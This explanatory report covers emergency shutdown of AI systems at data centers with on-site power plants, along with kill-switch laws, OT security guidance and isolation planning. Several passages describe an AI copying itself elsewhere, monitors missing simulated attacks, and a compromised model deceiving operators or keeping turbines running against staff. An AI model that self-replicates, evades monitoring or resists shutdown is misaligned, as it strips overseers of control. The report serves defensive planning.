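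*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. The Kill Switch Act would set some thresholds, such as 10 deaths. The paper also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem, which is a reason to act before such a threshold is reached.

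Detection is still unreliable. In Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic reports testing its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Even a perfect off switch would not have helped against those 20, because nobody would have known to use it.

### If copies are running elsewhere

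Critics of power cuts point out that a model can run in more than one place. Axios writes that there is "no single plug to pull", and Semafor writes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves. Running a copy also takes far less hardware than training the model did. Cutting power to a gigawatt campus would stop a training run there, but not a copy running on a few rented servers in another country.

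Even authorized copies can be hard to shut down when they run at many sites. Suppose a company runs a model at ten sites, and each shutdown has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An order to the company, as in the Kill Switch Act, is a better first step than ten separate power cuts because the company can stop all its authorized copies at once. Cutting the power is then the fallback for any site that doesn't respond.

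Supporters can reply that a partial shutdown still removes most of an AI system's computing power, and that losing a gigawatt would slow down almost anything the system was trying to do. This argument is convincing if the system needs a great deal of computing power, but weaker if it only needs to keep one copy running.

The timing of a shutdown also matters. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer examined drastic measures against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world, including shutting down the internet and using the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. He found serious limitations and risks in every option. Closing a valve at one site is easier and less risky, but it would work only if done before the AI had copied itself elsewhere.

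### Harm to users and lost evidence

Cutting power also stops a great deal of harmless work. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill has raised concerns about business continuity. Those concerns are justified, because a data hall may serve a hospital and the suspect model at the same time, and cutting its power would interrupt both.

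The bill partly addresses this by requiring that orders be proportionate and that the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. The department should also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version. A power cut can't be controlled as finely, but the builder of a data center can make it more selective by giving each hall its own breakers and keeping essential services out of the halls used for training, which is the easiest work to interrupt.

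Cutting the power suddenly can also destroy evidence. The bill would require companies to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its activity records. The weights are normally in storage and should survive, but anything held only in the servers' working memory would be lost. As at the smaller Polish heat plant, copies of the logs kept elsewhere would prevent most of this loss.

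### When the switch is a target

Any switch that officials can operate remotely is also a target for attackers. Under Senate Bill 6, Texas utilities will be able to disconnect each new data center that is on the transmission grid. If they all use automatic signals sent over a network, an intruder could use the same signals to disconnect many sites at once. The losses in Virginia give some idea of the result. A rival company or a foreign government might want to stop a competitor's training run, and could try to make the shutdown look like an accident.

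In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorization, according to Axios. Withholding the authorization would stop the chips even at a site disconnected from the grid, where a utility cannot cut the power. But a stolen signing key or a failure in the licensing service could affect every site that used those chips. The think tank said that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them.

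The best way to keep an intruder from triggering a shutdown is to make the final switch local and put people in charge of it. An official could telephone the site, the staff could call back on a number they already had, and two people could open the breakers together. An intruder would have to deceive or coerce those people at every site. A malicious insider would still be a risk, but a wrongful shutdown that follows the safe sequence would interrupt computing and shouldn't break a turbine.

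A local switch is slower than an automatic shutdown. OpenAI is working toward fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. For now, its responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, which would have left plenty of time for someone to walk to a breaker. In the Booz Allen test, though, one attack took just over 16 minutes. A site could reasonably let software pause jobs within seconds and keep the manual breakers for when the pause doesn't work. It would still need trained staff on duty at all hours who can stop a plant designed to keep running through almost anything.

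## The 2025 government guidance on AI in industrial control

A site is less likely to need an emergency shutdown if its AI never has the authority to do serious harm. The main official advice on limiting that authority is the *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on December 3, 2025. CISA and its Australian counterpart wrote it with the NSA, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. BP and several network security companies also contributed.

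The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology (OT).

### Four principles

The first principle is to understand AI. Owners should learn how it fails and train their staff to notice when it does. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes, or produce a plausible but false reading. Operators should therefore practice checking its output against another source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Owners should also settle in advance which duties belong to the AI's maker, the OT supplier and the firm that connects the two.

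The second is to consider whether the plant needs AI, since an established tool may do the job. The NSA (2025) says to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. Owners who go ahead should protect the data the AI uses, because network diagrams and safety documents stay useful to an attacker for years. They should also require vendors to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so an owner can acquire AI without choosing to, and the connection can give attackers a new way in.

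The third principle concerns governance and testing. Managers, engineers and security staff should agree on who is responsible for the AI, and try it on test equipment before using it in the working plant. They should also set a performance level below which the plant returns to control without AI. The agencies acknowledge that most international technical standards for AI were written for ordinary office computing.

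The last principle is to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Owners should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log its inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass the AI when it fails.

### AI at each level of a plant's network

The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of arranging a plant's computers into levels by their distance from the machinery. Controlled connections between the levels make it harder for an intruder on the office network to reach a turbine.

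| Level | Equipment | AI uses listed in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other devices on the machines | A source of data for models elsewhere |
| 1 | Controllers for individual machines or processes | Small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Plant controllers and operators' screens | Models that find early signs of trouble and alert operators |
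| 3 | Site-wide systems, including stores of past readings | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents for business work, and analysis of exported plant data |

In the table, narrower predictive models are typical at levels 0 to 3, closest to the machines, and language models are typical at levels 4 and 5. These are examples of current and possible uses, not restrictions, so an owner could put a language model at level 2 without breaking a rule, though this would depart from common practice. Vendors are already moving in that direction. In July 2026, for example, Emerson announced agents for its plant control system.

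### Limits on what AI may decide

CISA and its partners are firmest about safety, meaning the protection of people and property from physical harm. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models can fabricate information and may not be reliable enough. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so a model may answer the same question differently the next time.

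Changing the temperature at which a turbine shuts itself down is a safety decision, while raising its output within the normal range appears to be an operating decision. But a series of operating decisions can also become a safety problem, as the Aurora test showed by wrecking a generator with breaker commands that were each legitimate. An owner has to decide which settings and sequences count as safety matters before giving an agent any access.

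For everything else, the agencies advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision. This advice does not rule out software like Google's cooling system, which changes settings by itself within fixed bounds. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

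The guidance also says every process that uses AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant manually if the AI fails, so an owner would have to schedule regular practice without it.

### Sending data out without opening a path back

If a model logs in to the plant's network to collect readings, an intruder who takes over the model can use that login. The agencies therefore prefer that the plant push the data out to the AI. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfers through a holding area where the owner can audit the data.

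Even when a plant starts an ordinary network connection to push data out, the connection carries replies back, and a flaw in the software that reads those replies could let an intruder in. Stricter sites use a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other.

Any remaining access should be temporary where possible. James Maude of BeyondTrust, which sells access-control software, told SC Media that owners should reduce standing privileges, meaning permissions an account always holds. An intruder who steals an agent's identity gains much less if the agent's permissions have already expired.

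### A request to change a turbine's output

The guidance's detailed example is a system that predicts generator failures, and the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. An AI that tries to change something is a harder case, so here is an invented example.

An agent on the business network plans computing jobs. It predicts that a large job will start soon and requests that the plant raise one turbine's output from 15 to 18 megawatts. The engineers allow the agent to request anything from 12 to 20 megawatts and limit changes in output to 1 megawatt a minute.

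This request has to travel into the plant, but the agencies prefer data to flow out. The safest option is to show the request on a separate screen and have an operator type it into the plant controller. If that is too slow, a computer between the two networks can hold a short form with the turbine's number, the output and the start time. The plant's software collects the form, and the agent never logs in to OT.

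| Stage | What happens to the request for 18 megawatts | Advice it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The system records the request and the data behind it under an identity that only the agent uses | Keep the AI's identity distinct from those of people and other machines |
| Check | Software on the plant's side confirms that 18 is within the range and schedules a three-minute rise | Set safe operating bounds |
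| Compare | The operator reads the turbine's temperature and vibration on instruments the agent can't alter | Use alternative sensors |
| Approve | The operator accepts or rejects the change | Keep a human in the loop |
| Apply and watch | The plant controller makes the change, and goes back to its ordinary schedule if a reading leaves its bounds | Provide a fallback |

The check has to cover the whole plant. On an island, if one turbine's output rises by 3 megawatts before the job starts, the combined output of the others has to fall by 3 megawatts. A change that suits one turbine could push another below its safe minimum.

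Some requests should never reach the operator. Software would refuse a request for 25 megawatts as out of range. It would also refuse a request to raise the limit, because the form has no field for it and only an engineer can change the limit, using the plant's normal procedure. Disabling the vibration alarm is a safety decision, so the system should refuse that request and alert the security staff. If the agent kept alternating between requests for 12 and 20 megawatts, each would pass the range check, and only a rule about how often it can make requests would stop it.

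An intruder who took over the agent could still ask for any number between 12 and 20 and invent a convincing reason. Requiring the operator's approval adds little protection if the operator has only the agent's explanation to judge by.

### Approval under volume

An operator can easily examine one request, but an agent that made one every five minutes, as often as Google's cooling software changed its settings, would make 288 a day. Reviewing each for 20 seconds would take the operator just over an hour and a half a day. If ten requests a year were harmful, the operator would see about 10,500 requests for every harmful one, and would have good reason to expect the next to be harmless.

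CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and that people come to rely too much on automation. But they don't suggest how many decisions one person can properly review. Google's operators stopped manually approving AI advice because it was so tedious.

Automatic screening can make human review more realistic. Suppose a screen flagged 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. In a year it would flag nine harmful requests and about 1,050 harmless ones, or roughly three a day. An operator can review three requests a day with some care, though more than 99% would still be false alarms. The tenth harmful request would get through the screen, and the fixed limits would have to contain it. The owner could check that operators are still paying attention by occasionally inserting a bad request and seeing whether they reject it.

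I would therefore not count approval as a separate safeguard for routine changes.

### Do NERC's cybersecurity standards apply?

The guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. An owner can make parts of it binding on suppliers by contract, but nobody can use the guidance to force the owner to do so.

NERC's cybersecurity standards protect the Bulk Electric System and are mandatory for the companies they cover. NERC's *Project 2010-17 Definition of Bulk Electric System (Phase 2)* defines that system mainly by voltage and size. Generation connected at 100 kilovolts or more is included if a single unit is rated above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or the whole plant above 75 MVA. The plants at Abilene and Southaven are far above 75 MVA.

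However, the definition excludes generators on the customer's side of the retail meter if they provide no more than 75 MVA to the grid after the site's own use, and if either the generators or the customer's load has an arrangement for standby power. NERC (2011) explained that this exclusion overrides the size test. A 1,000-megawatt plant that exports nothing can therefore be outside the system, while a 100-megawatt plant that sells all its power to the grid is inside it.

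According to Mondaq's *FERC Proposes To Approve NERC's New Definition Of The "Bulk Electric System"*, the reasoning was that the grid doesn't need these generators. That is sensible for a factory with a modest plant of its own, but less convincing for a gigawatt data center, because if the data center's plant fails, its load may shift to the grid all at once under the standby arrangement.

How the exclusion applies depends on the site:

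- At Abilene, it probably covers the 360-megawatt plant, provided the plant is on Crusoe's side of the meter and exports little.
- Colossus 2 is harder to judge. The definition requires standby power without specifying how much, but Mondaq describes the generators as "fully backed up". The new grid supply may be too small to replace the whole plant. The plant is also in a different state from the data center, which may complicate the question of whose side of the meter it is on.
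- An island is almost certainly outside the standards. The federal law behind them, quoted in FERC's *Revision to Electric Reliability Organization Definition of Bulk Electric System*, concerns an interconnected transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable.

NERC can include or exclude particular equipment through an exceptions process, so it could try to include a large plant that it considered important to the grid.

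The new standards for data centers won't fill the gap soon. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation from the Texas grid operator, shows that the August drafts covered only sites supplied through equipment connected to the bulk power system, which again leaves out islands. The drafts would require owners to record when their main breakers open and close, including those for on-site generation where applicable. These records could help investigators after an attack. NERC's large-load group has passed the proposal for a security standard to a separate security group. FERC expects a plan for the next round of standards by March 1, 2027.

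### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity and gas, but the duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

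Fewer systems will qualify than the list suggests. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes three conditions in the European Commission's draft guidelines, all of which must be met: the AI is a safety component, it helps manage or operate infrastructure of a listed kind, and its user is an officially designated "critical entity". The same software at a data center without that designation would fall outside this part of the law.

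The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the first condition. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or better performance don't have one. The agent in the turbine example, which only matches output to computing jobs, would probably not be high-risk, although its mistakes could do more damage than those of many safety tools.

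In the European Commission's draft examples, an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center is high-risk. An AI that predicts a gas pipeline's maintenance needs is not high-risk, because the pipeline's safety systems work independently. An AI that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk either.

The line is less clear for software that finds anomalies in grid data. The draft treats it as high-risk when it supports decisions about matters such as shutdown procedures, but not when it only flags something for a human operator to check. The same program could easily do both. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that under the draft human involvement doesn't by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category, which makes the second example harder to explain. The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company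 Secure Privacy.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers a high-risk system already in service on the starting date only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Industrial control equipment stays in service for a long time, so a private plant that installs an AI safety component in November 2027 might run it into the 2040s without ever having to comply.

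### AI beside the plant

The joint guidance covers AI that an owner deliberately puts into OT. At an on-site plant, the most capable AI may be in the next building, with no role in running the turbines. The owner could follow all four principles and still have a training job that wears out a shaft, because the job affects the generator through the power cable. The Purdue model would place the data center's servers at the top with the business systems, or leave them out, even though they are electrically connected at the bottom, next to the machines.

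Some of the advice still helps with a neighboring AI. Tightly controlled network connections and one-way data transfers make it harder for a model to break in, whether or not it has a role at the plant. But the guidance sets no limits on how fast a computing load may change and gives no advice on relays that would disconnect a data hall.

An AI beside the plant also creates a circular dependency if it helps to run the plant. If the operators' assistant runs on servers powered by the turbines, it may go down when the turbines trip, just as the operators begin the unfamiliar job of restarting a plant with no outside supply. CISA and its partners tell owners to ask whether a vendor's AI can work on site without continuous cloud access. Here the owner would also need to ask which generator powers the AI, and keep the restart procedure on paper.

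## CI Fortify and the design of a plant that can be isolated

CI Fortify, a program that Australia began in 2025, asks the operators of power, water and other vital services to find and remove unintended dependencies, so that in a crisis they can disconnect from everyone else and keep working. A power plant has such a dependency if its operators can't restart it without the data center's computers.

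*CI Fortify*, from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, sets two goals. An operator should be able to run its vital operational technology (OT) for three months with no link to the internet, its own office network or any supplier. It should also be able to rebuild those systems quickly from offline backups, because an intruder may already be inside when the operator cuts the links. One of the paper's examples is the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, which shut down 8,850 kilometers of pipeline as a precaution in 2021 after intruders got into its ordinary IT. The shutdown left the East Coast short of fuel for a week.

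The United States joined in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA modeled its version on the Australian advice but asks operators to be able to run in isolation for "weeks to months." It tells them to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will have some access to their OT. On July 28, CISA (2026) announced detailed advice on isolation, which it published with the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the reasons that attackers are becoming more capable.

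### Six steps and a five-stage plan

The July document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems*, has six steps. First, operators identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. Second, they identify critical customers, such as military bases, and set a target, for example in megawatts, for what those customers need. Third, they group equipment by importance and exposure to attack.

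The fourth step is to map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access and any radio, mobile or satellite link, and to record who owns each one and what it carries. Such a map might have shown operators of the smaller Polish heat plant that a private mobile network led directly to its controllers. In the fifth step, operators build the points where staff can disconnect the vital systems, and in the sixth they write and test a plan for using them.

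The fifth step depends on the difference between physical separation, which means sharing no active equipment with other networks, and isolation, the ability to disconnect and keep operating. A physically separated plant may still be unable to isolate, for instance if it owns every switch but its turbine software stops after a week without contact with the maker's license server. The agencies treat separation as a precondition for physical isolation. Virtual networks use a software setting to divide one switch between several groups of users. The agencies accept them only as a temporary measure, because whoever controls the switch can remove the division.

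For an on-site plant, the most important rule in the July advice is that generators and uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) "should not be controllable from non-critical networks." The agencies were describing the equipment that keeps a control network powered, but at an on-site plant the rule also covers the generators that produce the plant's output. Followed strictly, it forbids letting a job scheduler start turbines or an administrator reconfigure a UPS from an office laptop.

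A data center's server network belongs with the networks that must not control the plant, because the turbines can run without it. This is true even though the server network is critical to the data center's customers.

The example plan is for an invented electricity transmission company, which disconnects in five stages as the threat grows:

1. Stop people who work from home from reaching OT.
2. Stop staff on the premises from reaching OT through their office computers.
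3. Disconnect OT from every other kind of network.
4. Disconnect the less important links to other companies' OT.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

Operators decide in advance what triggers each stage, and keep a copy of the plan on paper. The early stages cause little disruption, so a manager can order them on suspicion alone. At an on-site plant, operators would cut the links to the data center at stage three. If the plant and the data center share equipment, staff will learn only then what else they have disconnected.

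### Hidden dependencies

A data center has more computers, storage and network staff than a power station needs, so a plant beside one may be tempted to rent a few virtual machines from it instead of buying its own servers. The left column of the table lists shared services that the July advice warns about, and the right column applies each to a plant beside a data center.

| Shared service | What could happen to the plant if the data center fails or an intruder controls it |
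|---|---|
| Switches and routers | Operators' screens lose contact with the controllers |
| Logins and network names | Staff can't sign in, and computers can't find each other |
| Certificates, which machines use to prove their identity | Controllers refuse commands from the operators' own workstations |
| Time signals | Clocks drift apart, so logins fail and engineers can't put alarms in order |
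| Virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing one server | The control screens stop with the server, or show whatever its administrator wants |
| Storage | The plant loses its past readings, and programs that can't save data may freeze |
| Backups | Staff have nothing to reload, or reload a copy that the intruder altered |
| Stored settings and device software | Engineers can't set up a replacement controller |

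None of these services sends a command to a turbine, so an audit of who can control the plant might miss them all. The virtual machines are probably the most dangerous, because an AI agent with administrator rights over the data center's servers would also have access to the operators' screens.

Some dependencies take weeks to appear. Suppose a certificate lasts 90 days and the system renews it every 60 days. Whenever isolation begins, the certificate has between 30 and 90 days left, so it would always expire during a three-month isolation but never during a one-day test.

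A plant also depends on people outside it. In a wide crisis, every operator will be calling the same vendors, fuel suppliers and incident responders, and the July advice recommends settling in advance who gets priority. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) warns that a recovery procedure may need a software license server that the same crisis has made unreachable.

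### Meta's outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook (now Meta) lost contact with all its data centers for almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. The outage was an accident, not an attack. Facebook (2021) explained that during routine maintenance, a command meant to measure the capacity of its backbone, the network that joins its data centers, disconnected the whole backbone. A checking program should have blocked the command but had a bug.

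Facebook's domain name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach a data center, since that usually meant a local fault. This time none of them could reach one, so they all withdrew together, which made the outage worse. Three years later, the three-dip counters in Virginia similarly disconnected many data centers from the grid at once.

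The engineers' tools for diagnosing outages stopped working because they relied on those name servers. The separate emergency network that should have given them another way in also failed, though Facebook didn't explain why. Staff had to travel to the data centers, where the card key system had failed too, according to Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage*. Once inside, they lost more time because Facebook had deliberately made the equipment hard to alter.

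Facebook defended that tradeoff, arguing that better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. This is reasonable for a website, but at a power plant a locked door can keep staff from reaching a machine that is damaging itself. That is one more reason to fit the switch rooms and control cabinets with locks that open with a mechanical key.

Facebook had rehearsed outages in "storm" drills that took down a service, a data center or a whole region. That practice helped it bring the load back gradually after power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual sites, where a sudden return could have damaged electrical equipment. But Facebook had never rehearsed losing the backbone that everything else shared. The July advice makes the same point about isolation, warning that testing one vital system at a time may not reveal all the dependencies. Matthew Rogers, an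 industrial control expert at CISA, says in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, "until you test it for real on your whole system, you just don't know."

### An invented campus with a 300-megawatt plant

A hypothetical campus has no grid connection. Twelve gas turbines of 25 megawatts each power ten data halls, and each hall draws 25 megawatts including its cooling. The plant can therefore supply 300 megawatts, while the halls need 250. One AI company rents all the halls.

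**Accounts and networks.** The plant has its own switches, login server, clock, storage and backups, all inside its own fence. Plant accounts don't exist anywhere else, and no data center administrator has one. Staffing costs more than the equipment, because the data center's night shift can't look after the plant's network. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for leave.

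Turbine readings go out through a data diode, which physically can't carry anything back in. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partners in six other countries, explains that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. It also warns against adding a second, inward-pointing diode with software to process what arrives, because attackers could target that software. A badly installed diode can also cause faults by cutting off the replies that many programs expect.

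Simonovich and Beato want staff to monitor power, cooling and door access together, which seems to conflict with keeping these systems separate. The one-way link also resolves this conflict, because staff in one room can monitor data sent through a diode from each system without being able to send commands back. An analyst who spots trouble has to telephone the control room.

The AI company's scheduler can read how much power is available and keep its jobs within that limit, but it can't request another turbine. The plant therefore runs eleven turbines for a load that ten could carry, each at about 91% of its capacity. This wastes some fuel but covers the loss of any one turbine. Before an unusually large job, someone from the AI company calls the plant. The request form described earlier for AI agents would be quicker, but it needs an inbound connection to the plant, which this campus doesn't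 have.

Some of the plant's limits are built into hardware. Relays like those described earlier disconnect any hall whose load swings too sharply for the turbines to handle. Each turbine has an overspeed trip, and another device prevents a generator from connecting to the others when it is out of phase. A technician can change these settings only at the cabinet, with a key. NCSC suggests restricting the most important security controls to local access in this way.

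At the Saudi refinery, keys stayed in the program position because the controllers were ten minutes' walk away. So the controller cabinets on this campus stand next to the control room, and a lamp wired directly to each key switch stays lit while its key is in the program position. The lamps will often be on in the first months, while engineers are still tuning the turbines. The owner should not let the halls run at full load until all the lamps are off.

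The main gas pipe has a valve with a handwheel and no motor, just inside the fence, where the gas supplier's staff can also reach it. Automatic valves still close if there is a fire or a leak. The manual valve lets people shut off the gas when they don't trust the automatic ones.

The plant can restart without the data center. A small diesel generator with its own starting battery can power the controls, the oil pumps and the starter of the first turbine. Printed instructions, spare controllers and offline copies of the controllers' programs are in a locked room at the plant.

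The halls have to be reconnected in small steps. Suppose two turbines are running, with a combined rating of 60 megavolt-amperes and the same 5-second inertia constant as in the earlier example. Connecting a whole 25-megawatt hall at once would make the frequency fall by 60 × 25 / (2 × 5 × 60), or 2.5 hertz per second. After 0.6 seconds, the drop would reach the 1.5-hertz limit that Hossain and colleagues used. Connecting one megawatt of servers at a time would make the frequency fall by 0.1 hertz per second, which a governor can handle.

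| Measure | Main cost | Route it closes | What stays open | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts and networks | Extra staff and duplicate equipment | Commands from the data center, and most dependencies on it | The workload route, and insiders at the plant | Unplug every outside link for a week with the halls at full load |
| One-way data out | A spare turbine always running | Commands through the monitoring link | The workload route | Send harmless messages inward and confirm that none arrive |
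| Limits in hardware | Unwanted trips, and a visit for each change | Swings and commands beyond the limits | Slow wear within the limits | Feed each relay a false reading and see whether its breaker opens |
| Hand-worked fuel valve | Someone nearby at all hours | Dependence on software for stopping | Damage done before anyone closes it | Close it during planned maintenance |
| Restart without the data center | A diesel generator, spares and lost computing time | Dependence on the data center for restarting | An intruder's changes hidden in old backups | Shut everything down and restart from the printed instructions |

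If the yearly restart test took the halls offline for 12 hours, it would reduce the year's computing by about 0.14%. Engineers can look for expiring certificates and licenses with less disruption by setting the clock on a spare set of controllers forward three months.

Only the hardware limits address the workload route. All six steps of CI Fortify concern networks, so the plant's own engineers have to provide the relays, as well as batteries to smooth the load.

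Isolation also creates risks. During three months of isolation, the plant's software misses security updates, outside experts can't see its readings unless the diode stays connected, and staff carry files in on USB drives that may be infected. Someone who wants to get a report out quickly may also plug in a cable that reconnects the plant. The July advice tells operators to keep checking that the isolation is real, for example by trying to reach the isolated network from outside.

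### Continuity for whom?

A plant that can run for three months without outside help is well defended against an intruder on the internet. But if the danger comes from the AI in the data center, the plant would supply that AI with up to 540,000 megawatt-hours in that time. Simonovich and Beato see it as a strength that on-site generation can run a data center at full capacity indefinitely, but anyone trying to stop the data center would see this as the main difficulty.

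Isolating the plant doesn't isolate the AI. The five stages disconnect the turbines' controls, but the servers have their own internet links, which stay up unless someone cuts them separately. The worst combination is a plant that outside officials can't reach and a model that is still online. Cutting the servers' links limits what a model can reach but doesn't stop it computing, because the machines keep running, as they did at Facebook.

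Removing a plant's outside dependencies also removes ways to intervene. A turbine maker's ability to disable its machines remotely threatens continuity of operation, but it is also a possible way to stop the machines deliberately. A thorough CI Fortify project removes that ability.

The conflict is limited, though, because isolation protects the operators' ability to control the plant, including their ability to turn it off. A compromised model that could reach the turbine controls might keep the turbines running against the staff's wishes, but the model on the invented campus can't reach them. The AI stays on because the plant keeps supplying the halls, and the owner can write the isolation plan so that staff decide deliberately whether to continue that supply.

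In CI Fortify's second step, a utility sets its target by asking which customers can't do without power. An on-site plant has only one customer, so its target should rank the loads within the data center instead of just specifying 250 megawatts for the data halls. Cooling, fire protection, lighting and the computers that hold the logs come first. If those need 15 megawatts, a single turbine can carry them. Any hall that serves a hospital or emergency service comes next, and AI training comes last.

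The plan can then set different responses for different emergencies. If the threat is on the internet or the office network, the plant isolates itself and supplies power to every hall. If the servers are suspect, the plant isolates itself and disconnects the halls one at a time, keeping the cooling on until the servers have stopped.

Often nobody will know which it is. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant, for example, first blamed a contractor. The owner could set a deadline, perhaps an hour, after which the training halls shut down unless someone has shown that the servers are sound. Training would lose little because it can resume from saved snapshots. An intruder who learned of the rule could use it to interrupt training, but that would be much less harmful than leaving the halls running with compromised servers.

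Data center companies have a commercial reason to resist. In Data Center Frontier's *DCF Show Video*, Yuval Bachar, discussing ordinary grid shortages, points out that these companies promise their customers a certain availability, and asks what happens to that promise if the grid can take power back from a site with its own plant. A contract could exclude safety shutdowns from the promise, as many do for natural disasters, but the customer would have to agree, and on this campus the customer is the company whose AI is under suspicion.

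### Putting the means of stopping outside the computers

Cutting power to a building can be slow even when nothing is trying to prevent it. When OVHcloud's data center in Strasbourg caught fire in 2021, firefighters found electric arcs more than a meter long at the door of the power room. The local utility's technicians took two hours to cut the power, partly because the building had no cutoff mechanism, according to the fire service report quoted in TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*.

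Several designs would put a cutoff outside the data center's own systems. They differ mainly in who holds it.

| Design | Who can use it | How a compromised system might defeat it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-worked breakers for each hall | Site staff | By deceiving the staff | They work for the company that wants to keep running |
| A switch outside the building, wired directly to the hall breakers | Staff or the fire service | Only with someone's physical help | A trespasser could use it too |
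| A hand-worked valve on the gas pipe | Plant staff or the gas supplier | By running on stored fuel | It also stops the cooling |
| A remote switch | A government agency | By blocking or forging the signal | One stolen password could stop many sites |
| A timer that opens the hall breakers unless two people reset it by hand each day | Whoever declines to reset it | By deceiving both people | A missed reset stops legitimate work |

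The remote switch is the only design in the table that depends on a network, so it fits badly with CI Fortify, which tells operators to expect networks to fail in a crisis. Its advantage is that officials don't need cooperation from anyone at the site. The timer provides some of this benefit without a network, because the site stops by itself if staff leave or can't get in. But with a timer, an ordinary staffing problem causes an outage, which few customers would accept today.

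On the invented campus, the outside switch and the gas valve work well together. The switch stops the computers but leaves the cooling running, and a simple controller behind it can open the hall breakers a few seconds or minutes apart to avoid straining the turbines. The valve belongs partly to another company and shares no wiring with the switch. It remains useful only if the owner gives up a large store of backup fuel, which CI Fortify would otherwise encourage. Simonovich and Beato give 12 hours of backup power and water as the usual minimum goal for a data center. Meeting that goal for all ten halls would take 3,000 megawatt-hours, and the halls could then keep running for 12 hours after the valve closed. A better compromise is to store only enough diesel to restart the plant and run the cooling, although a pipeline failure will then stop the halls.

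### Cost and unmapped connections

Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, thinks CI Fortify mostly repeats old advice on business continuity. In CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026), he argues that it would require a lot of standby equipment, which many companies won't pay for.

His objection is strongest for old utilities, which would have to separate networks that have merged over decades. A new on-site plant can be built with separate networks from the start. It needs switches, a login server and control screens anyway, and owning them instead of borrowing them adds little to the price of twelve turbines. The larger expenses are the additional staff and the spare turbine, which cost money every year. An owner in a hurry will be tempted to postpone these measures until after the halls open, when separating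 the networks means shutting down computers that are earning money.

James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, told CSO Online that most operators can't list their third parties, and can't plan to work without them until they can. His company would profit from solving this problem, but the Polish attack supports his claim. On-site plants may find this harder than utilities do, since many suppliers install equipment in a short time. NCSC notes that an unsecured radio link may not appear on any network diagram. A buyer could withhold the final payment until each supplier has declared its connections, then have someone check the site for undeclared ones with a radio scanner.

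No law requires owners to follow CI Fortify. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which sells advice on such matters, expects that regulators, insurers and courts may still treat it as a baseline after an incident, so an owner who ignored it could have trouble justifying that decision. No case has yet tested this prediction.

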